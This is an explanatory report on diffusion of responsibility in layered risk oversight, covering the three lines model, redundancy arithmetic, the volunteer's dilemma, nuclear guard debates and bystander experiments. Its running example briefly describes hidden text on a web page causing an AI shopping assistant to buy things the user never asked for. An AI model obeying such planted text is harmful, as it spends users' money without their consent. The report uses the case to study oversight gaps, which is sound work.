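# Diffusion of responsibility in layered risk oversight

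## What is layered risk oversight, and what is the objection to it?

In layered risk oversight, two or more people or bodies have a duty to catch the same risk. A bank may ask its traders, risk department and auditors to watch for the same kind of loss, and a hospital may ask two nurses to check the same dose. The usual reason is redundancy, since one person can catch what another misses. The objection is that each person may feel less duty to act when others share that duty, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. If this happens among overseers, adding a layer could make oversight worse while making the organisation more confident in it.

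Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant that can make purchases for its users. Text hidden on a web page could cause the assistant to buy something the user never asked for. The engineer who built the purchasing feature has tested that it works, and leaves such attacks to the safety reviewer. The safety reviewer reads the engineer's test report, finds a line about web content, and assumes the engineer has covered hidden text. Before the launch, an auditor confirms that a safety review took place and that the right person signed it. None of the three has checked for this risk, though each had a fair reason to think somebody else had.

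### The three lines model

The engineer, the reviewer and the auditor correspond to the parts of the three lines model, formerly called the "three lines of defence". Operating managers own risks (first line), specialists support and challenge them (second line), and internal audit checks both (third line). The standard description, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), also puts a governing body, usually a board of directors, above the three lines and external assurers beside them.

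The board answers to shareholders, regulators and other stakeholders for overseeing the organisation. It decides how much risk the organisation will accept, and gives management the authority and money to pursue its objectives. Management contains the first and second lines. First-line staff make and deliver the products, manage the risks that come with them, and report to the board on both. Second-line staff, such as compliance officers and security specialists, provide expertise, and monitor and challenge what the first line does. Internal audit sits outside management and reports to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head of audit without managers present. Assurance here means an independent judgement, given to a board or the public, on whether controls work. External assurers, such as an outside audit firm, add a further judgement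 where a law or regulator requires one, or where the board or management asks for it.

The second line has the most awkward position. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and the law often requires a similar arrangement in regulated financial firms. But the IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. Responsibility for managing a risk stays with the first line, no matter how many others oversee it. The risk owner is the person who must manage a given risk and answer for it, and in the model this is one of the people who run the business.

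Read strictly, then, the model gives three groups different tasks. One manages the risk, another questions how it is managed, and internal audit judges whether the managing and the questioning work. The IIA also asks management and internal audit to coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplication, overlap or gaps. A defender could fairly say that the model is a remedy for diffusion of responsibility, since it makes clear which part belongs to whom. But all three groups still have a duty that bears on the same risk, and the IIA allows a team, or even one person, to hold first-line and second-line roles at once. The IIA warns in a footnote that the lines are not departments and that their numbers do not describe a sequence. This warning is needed because the phrase "lines of defence" can easily suggest a queue in which each line stops whatever the previous one lets through.

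Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, found that picture in the diagrams that large audit firms drew for their clients. Her doctoral thesis is based on more than 60 interviews and 17 weeks of observation at financial institutions in London. The diagrams differed on who belonged in each line: PwC put human resources in the first and KPMG put it in the second, and KPMG added external audit to the third. The staff she spoke to in the second and third lines all used those labels for themselves. Nobody she spoke to in the first line did, even though the model makes them the owners of risk, and many of them did not know what "first line" meant. She observed only two firms closely, so this may not hold everywhere.

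### An obscure origin and a fast spread

Nobody seems to know who invented the model. Zhivitskaya reports guesses that it came from the military or from sport. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, recommended most of the model without using its name. It said every bank should have four forms of oversight: by the board, by people outside the daily running of a business area, by direct supervisors within it, and by independent risk and audit functions. In a 2003 document, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, observed that a number of firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach. Some consultants later claimed that the FSA had required it, but Zhivitskaya could not confirm this. The economist Roman Kräussl also wrote of lines of defence in 2003, but he meant protections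 for the international financial system: market discipline, supervision of banks, and surveillance of the whole system.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 made the model popular. One risk committee chair, who by then had worked in banking for a dozen years, recalled hearing little about it before 2007 or 2008. In 2009 a British government review urged banks to set up board risk committees, which gave the second line a committee to report to, much as internal audit already reported to the audit committee. In 2012 the Basel Committee set out the three lines in its guidance on internal audit, and in January 2013 the IIA published its own version for organisations of every kind. The IIA dropped the word "defense" in July 2020, reasoning that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection.

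Surveys differ on how many organisations use the model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which proposes applying the model to AI companies, collects the main figures. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it as the IIA describes it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said that their organisation had implemented it. The figure was 96% among financial institutions.

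The larger survey's figure of 14,518 covers everyone who took part, but *Who Owns Risk?*, Sobel's report on the same data, gives 11,255 for the question about the three lines. FM magazine's *Using three lines of defence to manage internal controls* reports a lower number, also from a global survey of internal auditors, with 56% of organisations using the model and regarding internal audit as its third line. All these respondents were auditors describing a scheme that gives auditors a prominent place. The surveys are good evidence that the vocabulary is common, but weaker evidence that organisations have three distinct lines. According to Sobel, 13% of those who used the model said the distinction between the second and third lines was unclear. About a fifth of respondents to another question said internal audit was itself responsible for enterprise risk management, the company-wide risk work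 that a third line should check.

### The objection

The objection to layered risk oversight is summed up in a line that Schuett quotes from *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018): "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The line is closer to an account of what critics say than to a verdict on the model by Zhivitskaya and Howard Davies, a former chairman of the FSA. In their abstract, they attribute to others ("some argue") the view that diffusing responsibility reduces accountability and effectiveness, and they raise the false sense of security as a question. Zhivitskaya had used nearly the same line in her thesis three years earlier, introduced by "one could argue that", just after a parliamentary commission's criticism of the model in banks. The thesis presents it as an aphorism, with no measurement to support it.

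The two reach a fairly favourable conclusion about the model. In a passage Schuett quotes, they call it "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". He also cites them for the argument that further lines would over-complicate it. But they describe its effectiveness as untested, so their praise is only for its design.

The practitioners Zhivitskaya interviewed were similarly split. One risk committee chair called the model "probably the least worst". Another worried about responsibility for a risk being passed on until it "gets taken away from the business", which is the same complaint as the slogan's. A third thought that having someone from risk, compliance or audit shadow every transaction would be fairly safe, but expensive and unpleasant to work under. This third practitioner assumed that extra checkers add safety, which contradicts the slogan.

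Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, though there is some evidence that internal audit, taken alone, does good. He tentatively suggests that studies are lacking because researchers cannot run randomised trials on company structure, and because firms implement the model so differently that comparisons mean little. Past scandals are only weak evidence against the model, since the firms involved may have implemented it badly.

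Many of the known weaknesses also don't come from sharing a duty. Schuett's list includes first-line staff whose incentives favour profit over caution, and second-line staff who lack the expertise to challenge them or are too close to them. A single overseer with poor skills or bad incentives would also fail, so these weaknesses don't support the slogan, which requires failures caused by sharing.

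### Four claims in one slogan

Part of the difficulty is that the slogan combines at least four claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the rest.

**Each overseer tries less.** The safety reviewer spends an hour on the assistant instead of the day she would have spent, because an engineer has already tested it and an auditor will check it later. This is an example of what psychologists call social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. The right evidence for it is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to do the same check either alone or knowing that someone shares the duty, then measure the time spent or errors found. A bad release with three signatures on it is not enough evidence, because the reviewer might have been just as hasty on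 her own. Even a proven drop in effort would not show that the company is worse off, since two less careful checks may still catch more than one careful check.

**Some risks belong to nobody.** Everyone may be working as hard as they can, but hidden text falls between what the engineer regards as his job and what the reviewer regards as hers. An investigator could check for this by comparing a list of the company's risks with a list of the people who own them, or by asking each overseer separately who handles hidden text and comparing the answers. The conflicting diagrams that Zhivitskaya collected and the 13% in Sobel's report show unclear boundaries, where one would expect risks to get lost, but they do not show that any risk was lost. Showing that would require a harm or near miss that traces back to something outside everybody's remit. The slack described in the claim about effort comes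 from too much overlap, while unowned risks come from too little, so a company that fixes one problem could make the other worse.

**Nobody can be blamed afterwards.** The Grenfell Tower fire in London illustrates this problem. Gill Kernick, writing in a magazine of the London School of Economics (LSE), linked the 72 deaths to diffuse responsibilities. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that when the second phase of the public inquiry opened in January 2020, the inquiry's lawyer, Richard Millett, said each firm involved in refurbishing the building had laid out a detailed case that it had relied on others and that the failure was "someone else's fault". This is good evidence that sharing a task makes it easy to blame others. It is much weaker evidence that the firms were careless at the time because they relied on one another, since a firm facing legal claims has reason to blame others whatever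 it did. A proper test would compare many failures to see whether investigators identified an answerable person more often when one person had held the duty.

**Leaders feel safer than they are.** A false sense of security means believing that oversight is stronger than it is and taking more risk as a result. To find evidence of it, researchers would need to measure both what leaders believed the oversight would catch and what it would have caught. They could ask a board how likely a serious flaw is to get past all three lines, then plant some flaws and count how many get through. They would also want to know whether the board approved riskier releases after it added a line.

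This can happen even when overseers are diligent. Schuett cites Zhivitskaya's point that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. A board that depends on reports from both lines has an even less direct view. Assurance is also partly meant to produce confidence. In September 2024 the IIA updated its paper on the model to match the glossary of its new auditing standards. The glossary defines assurance as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance and controls, judged against established criteria. Whether that confidence is deserved depends on the criteria and on the work behind the statement.

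More reports don't necessarily make a board feel safe, however. In *Combined Assurance*, a companion report to Sobel's, Huibers quotes a board member who complained of getting "too much assurance" and no balanced view of what to act on. A director in that position may be badly informed and know it, which is a problem of overload rather than false security.

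## How could adding an overseer make oversight weaker?

The case for adding an overseer rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a checker catches 70% of faults, and a second checker, equally good, goes over the same work. If the second catches 70% of the faults that got past the first, the two together catch 91%. More generally, if each of n checkers has a chance p of catching a fault, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

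1 − (1 − p)^n

A third checker raises the figure to 97%. The formula holds only if the checkers are independent, meaning that one checker's miss doesn't make another's more likely.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the engineering use of this idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting whatever result most of them gave. If a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that it and an identical, independent backup both fail is 1 in 100 million. Nobody could run enough laboratory tests to measure a rate that low, so engineers calculate it instead.

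In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the argument to public administration in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He described a flight that had a problem with its rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau attributed the airliner's reliability to its being "a very redundant system". He thought overlapping government offices, which others considered wasteful, gave the same protection.

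The formula also gives a break-even point, the catch rate below which two checkers miss more faults than one. A sole checker who catches 70% of faults misses 30%. If each checker's catch rate is q once they share the work, the pair misses a fault with probability (1 − q)^2. This is greater than 0.3 only if q is below about 45%, so each checker would have to lose more than a third of her catch rate for the pair to do worse.

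That is a large loss, but a smaller one is enough when the sole checker is better. If she catches 90% alone, a pair does worse once each catches less than 68%. If she catches 99%, the pair does worse once each falls below 90%. A second checker who does nothing still leaves the pair at 70% if the first works as hard as before, so the harm comes when the first checker eases off because of the second.

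This assumes that every checker works as hard as she would alone, acts on what she finds, looks at all of the work, and misses different things from her colleagues. It also assumes that the number of faults stays the same. Any of these assumptions can fail, but only reduced effort and failure to act are diffusion of responsibility. One test is to imagine that no overseer knows the others exist. If the problem would then disappear, sharing the duty probably caused it, and if not, something else did.

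### Reduced effort

The safety reviewer who spends an hour on the assistant instead of a day may feel less duty to check it, or she may reason that her work is worth less. If the engineer catches 70% of the faults, including 70% of those she could find, an hour of her time prevents less than a third of the harm it otherwise would. Spending less time on the assistant could be sensible if she has something better to do. Both explanations require her to know about the engineer.

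Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, put numbers on this effect in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. As Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes it, Sagan's model starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each guard added takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn tried a small change. He had each addition multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, so that guards lose 15% of what they have left. Putting both versions through the redundancy formula gives these results:

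| Guards | Each guard, losing 15 points per addition | Whole force | Each guard, losing 15% per addition | Whole force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. In Bunn's version, the force is still 91% effective with six guards, and it takes fourteen to do slightly worse than one. With a 5% loss per added guard, effectiveness rises quickly to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

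Bunn finds his version more plausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become worthless at six. This is a fair point against the collapse to zero, but it doesn't settle the milder dispute, because those people might well overrate their sixth guard. Neither curve comes from data, and Bunn says that no public data exist on how strong these effects are and that the curve's shape may differ between facilities and cultures. Even in Sagan's version, the second guard helps.

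Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force whose managers keep hiring until they think security is good enough. He concluded that shirking alone wastes effort but doesn't make the system backfire. This conclusion depends heavily on managers continuing to hire. In a conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards work at full strength when the force is the right size, at 70% when it is a fifth too large, at 60% when it is half too large, and never below 55%. On those figures, going from ten guards to twelve would cut the force's combined strength from 10 to 8.4, and restoring it to 10 would take about eighteen guards. Managers who could afford to keep hiring would make up the loss, but an organisation that added only one overseer might be left with weaker oversight than before.

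### Waiting for somebody else to act

Overseers can also fail to act on a fault they have found. Suppose several of them notice that a product is dangerous. Any one of them could stop its release by filing a report, but whoever filed it would lose some time and goodwill.

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game and explicitly links it to diffusion of responsibility. Everyone receives a benefit B if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than B. A sole overseer always acts, because B − c is greater than zero. With two or more overseers, each would rather someone else acted.

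Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gives the standard solution. There are n lopsided outcomes in which one person acts and the rest leave it to her, but people who can't talk to each other have no way to settle on one of them. Theorists therefore usually look at the outcome in which everyone behaves alike and acts with the same probability. Nobody would leave such a choice to chance unless acting and holding back were worth the same to her on average. If q is the chance that any one person holds back, the chance that all the others do is q^(n−1), so

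B − c = B(1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q = (c/B)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n people hold back is q^n, or

(c/B)^(n/(n−1))

If c is a fifth of B, the chance that nobody acts is 4% for two people, 9% for three and 13% for five. It keeps rising with the size of the group but never goes above 20%. Each person acts 80% of the time in a pair but only 33% of the time in a group of five, and the extra people do not make up for the difference. Since acting and holding back are worth the same, each person gets B − c on average, the same as she would get as the sole overseer.

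The result depends on the strong assumptions that everybody has noticed the problem, one person's action is enough, and all face the same cost and benefit. It also assumes that they care only about their own payoffs and that nobody punishes silence. Finally, they must choose at the same moment without knowing what the others have done, a condition that *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) states explicitly. But overseers can often see whether a colleague has filed a report. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) showed that people who can watch each other must instead decide how long to wait before stepping in. The likely harm is then delay, which may be trivial or very serious depending on how fast the damage grows.

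The assumption that everybody has noticed the problem matters most for oversight, because it removes the main reason for having a second overseer. Suppose each overseer notices only 70% of problems, independently of the others, and acting still costs a fifth of the benefit. A sole overseer now misses 30% of problems. In a pair, anyone who notices a problem should act, because there is a 30% chance that her colleague hasn't noticed it, and acting is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 20%. The pair therefore misses 9%, as the redundancy formula predicts. In a group of five, people who notice a problem sometimes hold back, and the group misses 13%. That is worse than the pair but still much better than a sole overseer. At this cost, a pair would do worse than a sole overseer only if each overseer noticed more than 96% of problems. For a group of five, the threshold is 87%.

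So the dilemma is most worrying for problems that everyone can see and nobody wants to raise. Even there, the prediction about large groups has held up poorly in experiments. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But as Guha reports, the chance that nobody volunteered fell once groups passed a certain size, and could reach zero. Guha also cites a 1995 experiment by Axel Franzen in which somebody always acted in groups of more than nine.

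Guha's explanation is that some people assume the worst about others and so always act. It assumes that every group has exactly its share of such people, so if they make up a fifth of the population, a group of five always includes one. If groups of five were picked at random, about a third would have none. This matters because layered oversight usually involves a handful of people or teams, and most of the reassuring experimental results are about larger groups.

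*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) covers a version of the dilemma in which each volunteer loses less as more people step forward. Objecting to a product launch is plausibly like this, since four people who object together each risk less than one who objects alone. If the loss is small enough to begin with, a larger group can then be more likely to act.

### Gaps where duties meet

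In the redundancy formula, every checker looks at everything. In practice each has a remit, and some faults may fall outside all of them. Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of the faults they look at, but 10% of faults are in neither remit. Together they catch 91% of the other 90%, or 82% overall. If more than about 23% of faults are in neither remit, the pair does worse than one checker who looks at everything. If the two split all the work evenly with no overlap, they catch 70% between them, so the company pays for two people but gets no redundancy.

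Downer describes a gap of this kind in the regulation of aircraft. When an engine fails on a twin-engine plane, either a machine or the pilot has to decide which one failed. If a machine decides, the manufacturer has to prove that the machine is reliable. If the pilot decides, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the pilot is reliable, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assesses flight crews separately. Leaving the decision to the pilot therefore improves the aircraft's paperwork, although the plane may be no safer. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 got this decision wrong. They shut down the working engine, and the plane crashed near Kegworth in England.

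When there is a gap in oversight, no overseer believes the duty is theirs, so there is no sense of duty that sharing could weaken. People often call this diffusion of responsibility anyway, because in both cases nobody ends up at fault. Keeping the overseers unaware of each other would make gaps less likely if it led each of them to check everything, but it would not remove a gap written into their job descriptions.

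The two can also occur together. The engineer who leaves testing for hidden text to the safety reviewer may have misunderstood where his job ends, or he may know he should test for it and trust her to do it for him. An investigator who found only that nobody had tested for it could not tell which was true without knowing what the engineer thought his job was at the time.

### Common-cause failure

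Suppose three layers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have one shared cause, such as a mistake in a test report that all three rely on. All three layers then miss about 5% of faults, fifty times as many as if their misses were independent. A fourth layer that relied on the same report would barely reduce this.

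Downer collects several examples from aerospace:

- In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the plane had dropped below the ash.
- In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three of its hydraulic systems.
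- In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its backup was identical, and shut down for the same reason within milliseconds.
- On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same maintenance staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each.

The Lockheed case is the closest to human oversight. As far as Downer's account shows, the staff made the same mistake three times, and nobody was relying on a colleague to correct it. To fly twin-engined planes over wide oceans, airlines must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

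Engineers try to reduce common causes of failure by designing the backup differently from the original. According to Downer, experiments suggest that this is safer than using identical parts but less safe than true independence would be. One reason is that some situations are hard for every design. The same applies to people. Suppose half of all faults are easy and every checker catches them, while each checker catches only 40% of the hard half. Each checker then catches 70% of all faults. A pair catches 64% of the hard faults and 82% of all faults, instead of the 91% expected if all faults were equally hard. This shortfall arises even if neither checker slacks off or copies the other. Overseers with the same training who read the same documents are likely to find the same faults hard.

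Even so, three layers that miss 5% are better than one that misses 10%. A shared cause makes extra layers less useful than they look, but it can't by itself make them worse than a single layer. That happens only if each added layer brings a new danger. Downer gives a deliberately extreme example of a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane to an explosion or a total loss of power is 2.8%. With four, it is 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing all power. Boeing has argued for the same reason, with far smaller probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines.

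Oversight can bring dangers of this kind too. In earlier research on the American missile-warning system, Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backups had nearly started nuclear wars. An extra reviewer with access to secret designs could leak them. These risks are real, but they would be just as large if every overseer believed she was the only one.

### Added risk-taking

An extra overseer may lead managers to take more risks, even if the overseers work as before. Suppose a company with one checker takes on 10 faulty projects a year. The checker catches 70% of them, so 3 get through. The company then hires a second checker, and its managers believe that the pair catches 91%. If they are content with 3 failures a year, they can accept 33 faulty projects, since 9% of 33 is about 3. But if the pair really catches 80%, 6.6 get through, more than twice as many as before, even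 though the pair catches a larger share than the single checker did.

The harm here comes from the false belief combined with the extra projects. If the company had stayed at 10 faulty projects, the pair would have let 2 through, and the company would have been safer than before even though managers overestimated their oversight. If the pair had caught 91%, the company would still have had about 3 failures with the extra projects, because it would have used the whole safety gain to do more business. Its customers might object, but its managers need not have been mistaken about anything.

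Managers may overestimate how well a pair of checkers works because they multiply the miss rates as if the checkers were independent, or because they cannot tell that one checker has stopped working. In 1995 the FAA criticised a backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control because it was used so seldom that it could fail without anyone knowing, and the plane might then fly for a long time with no protection against a second failure. Similarly, an oversight team that rarely reports a problem may be doing excellent work with little to find, or hardly any work.

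The Space Shuttle Challenger is a more serious example. NASA had long known that the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters were troublesome. But each seal had a second one behind it, and no failure had ever got through both, so NASA thought this was very unlikely to happen. Downer, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's history of the disaster, suggests that the decision to launch in 1986 might partly reflect overconfidence in the backup. This explanation concerns the people who decided to fly, and it doesn't require that anyone inspecting the seals had become lazy.

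In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, added risk-taking alone did not make security worse. The simulated managers corrected the system by opening more risky facilities when security looked good and cutting back when it looked bad, although the system tended to settle close to the point at which infiltrators could make it fail. The correction worked because the managers always learned the true level of security, after a delay of about six months. A board that hears only what its overseers choose to tell it may never learn the true level, and would then have no reason to cut back.

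### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States began emergency efforts to put more guards at nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to go further. Sagan, writing about these efforts, pointed out that leaders need to be seen doing something after a disaster, and that hiring guards is the simplest response. He warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. This report calls these common-cause failure, reduced effort and added risk-taking.

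For guards, the main common cause is a traitor among them. If each guard has a 1% chance of working for the attackers, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one traitor, and a force of twenty has an 18% chance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the failure to remove Sikh bodyguards from the security unit of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, after her crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of them killed her that October. The case shows that guards can be the threat, but it gives little evidence about whether a smaller unit would have saved her.

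Bunn accepted that guards affect each other's performance, and gave other reasons why a growing force might perform worse. Overtime tires people, hurried hiring means weaker background checks and less training, and firms worried about profits may hold down pay. Interviews with guards at some American plants suggested that all of this was happening after 2001. These causes are distinct from diffusion of responsibility, although an outsider who saw only that a larger force was performing worse might easily mistake their effects for shirking.

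He also gave reasons why more guards might make each one better. Some guards had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. They would be more likely to stay and fight if there were enough of them to win. A larger force can also have two people present wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe, while a small one may not have enough staff. A larger force is more likely to contain a traitor but better able to survive one, since a traitor who could be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers probably would not be among twenty.

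In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, infiltration was the only one of Sagan's three routes that could by itself make adding guards reduce security. But this result came largely from his assumptions that managers could properly supervise ten guards and that the rate of infiltration rose from 0.1% with eleven guards to 1% with twelve. When he increased supervision along with the number of guards, security no longer fell. New overseers therefore need supervision too, which takes more resources.

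Other replies questioned whether redundancy was the right idea. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought it had little relevance to nuclear security. As Ghaffarzadegan explains the objection, one guard can't necessarily do the job alone, so a second guard is not a backup for the first. The same could be said of a strict reading of the three lines model, since an auditor who checks whether a safety review took place is not repeating the review. The redundancy formula applies only to faults that more than one overseer would look for. By Ghaffarzadegan's account, Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe.

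Shirking is easy to blame after a failure, but the number of reviewers who missed a fault isn't enough to show why they missed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman discussed Sagan's article and gave the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspected that they missed the problem partly because so many people were checking, and he claimed that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding it. He may be right, but the reviewers could also have been diligent and all worked from the same misleading drawings, or perhaps nobody's checklist included the switches. Each of these explanations would call for a different remedy.

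Bunn proposed collecting better evidence from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. These could show how guard forces of different sizes perform. Bunn recognised that they are poorly suited to measuring shirking, because guards know when a test is under way and are unlikely to slacken during it. At a 2017 event recorded in *Insider Threats* (2017), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Sagan recalled that the exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

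## Do people do less when others share the duty?

An overseer has to look for problems and then act on the ones she finds. Psychologists have mostly studied these two tasks separately. Bystander experiments test whether people act on an emergency they have already noticed, while social loafing experiments test how hard people work at a shared task. A few researchers have asked pairs of people to check the same work, which is the closest laboratory equivalent to layered oversight.

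### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in a residential part of New York. The *New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had seen the attack and that none had called the police. Commentators blamed moral decay and the alienation of city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed instead that the witnesses held back partly because there were so many of them. Each could feel that others shared the duty to help, expect only a small part of the blame if nobody helped, and assume that somebody had already called.

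To test this, they invited students at New York University to discuss personal problems over an intercom, each from a separate room. Each session had only one real student, and the other voices were recordings. One of the voices mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and call for help, and about two minutes later his microphone cut out. The real student could not talk to the others or find out what they were doing. The experimenter had said he would not be listening, so she could get help only by leaving her room. Darley and Latané timed how long she took to leave, and stopped the session after six minutes.

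The main comparison covers 52 women. The last column of this table applies the redundancy formula to the results for individuals.

| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Helped before the seizure ended | Average time to help | Chance that at least one bystander helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

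If bystanders act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − 0.62)^2 = 0.86 for two bystanders and 1 − (1 − 0.31)^5 = 0.84 for five. Although a student who believed that four others were listening was less than half as likely to help as one who thought she was alone, five such students would together have been about as likely to produce help as one student alone.

People who say that when several people are in charge, no one really is, are drawing a conclusion about the group from a claim about each person. That conclusion was wrong here, because although sharing the duty greatly reduced what each student did, the victim would still have received help.

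The larger group would have delayed help for the victim, however. Darley and Latané used the same formula to work out how quickly help would have come. After 45 seconds, there was about a 50% chance that a lone bystander would have helped, but no chance that anyone in a group of five would have. After the first minute, the chance that at least one person would help was high for groups of every size. The four extra people made help slower at first and no more likely by the end of the seizure, so a company that paid for five overseers and got these results would have reason to be disappointed.

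The three figures in the last column are close partly by luck. Only 4 of the 13 students in the largest groups helped before the seizure ended. The figure for five bystanders would be 73% if one fewer had done so and 91% if one more had. The calculation also assumes that bystanders don't influence each other, which was true in this experiment because each student was the only real bystander.

In one version of the experiment, five students believed that the only other bystander was a premedical student who had worked on emergency wards. All five helped, in an average of 60 seconds. The sample is too small to prove much, but there is no sign that they left the emergency to the expert. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that the presence of others had not affected what they did. The results show that it had, so asking overseers whether they rely on each other may be a poor way to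 find out.

### What happened in other emergencies

The finding that individuals help less when others are present is well supported. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a modest effect. By a common conversion, if half of all people would help when alone, about 35% would help when someone else was present. If two bystanders acted independently, at least one would help nearly 60% of the time, so the victim would still be more likely to get help with two bystanders than with one.

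The size of the effect varied widely around this average, though. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants than when they were passive actors or were not physically present. Experiments that use recorded voices or passive actors may therefore exaggerate how much people hold back in ordinary groups.

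The slogan does seem to be right in one case. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer in which participants could go to help a woman whose companion was becoming violent. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants helped if they were alone, but only 6% did if another apparent participant was sitting with them. If two people each had a 6% chance of helping, the woman would have only a 12% chance of getting help, far less than the 50% she had with one person. When the man was large and brutal, 44% helped alone and 40% helped in company, so two people would give her a 64% chance of getting help.

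These sums are rough, because people in the same room can watch each other, and each may take the other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The contrast is still worrying for oversight, because a problem in a company often looks minor when somebody first notices it, as with a line about web content in a test report, which is more like the small man than the large one.

Recordings of real conflicts are more reassuring. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town, and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost 4 of them did something to help. The odds that someone intervened were about 1.1 times as high for each additional bystander. At that rate, if one conflict had an 80% chance of intervention, a similar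 conflict with ten more bystanders would have about a 91% chance.

The researchers counted a calming gesture as an intervention, which may have inflated the figure, but the recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not detect anyone who intervened only by speaking. Earlier studies based on official files or observers in bars produced figures from 11% to 74%, and Philpot and colleagues think these methods missed many interventions. Their recordings came mainly from nightlife and business districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The link between the number of bystanders and intervention is only a correlation.

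They also did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a larger crowd. About three quarters of the bystanders did not intervene, and nobody knows how many of them would have intervened if they had been alone. If each of 16 bystanders had an independent 23% chance of intervening, nobody would help in between 1% and 2% of conflicts. In fact, nobody helped in 9%. Some of this gap probably comes from conflicts with few bystanders. But some conflicts may also have discouraged everyone from intervening, much as some faults are hard for every checker to find.

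The bystanders in the recordings could see each other. Philpot and colleagues also cite Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments in which bystanders were separated but knew about each other. Victims were again more likely to get help when there were more bystanders. Overseers who work in different offices and receive the same report are more like these separated bystanders than the ones in the recordings.

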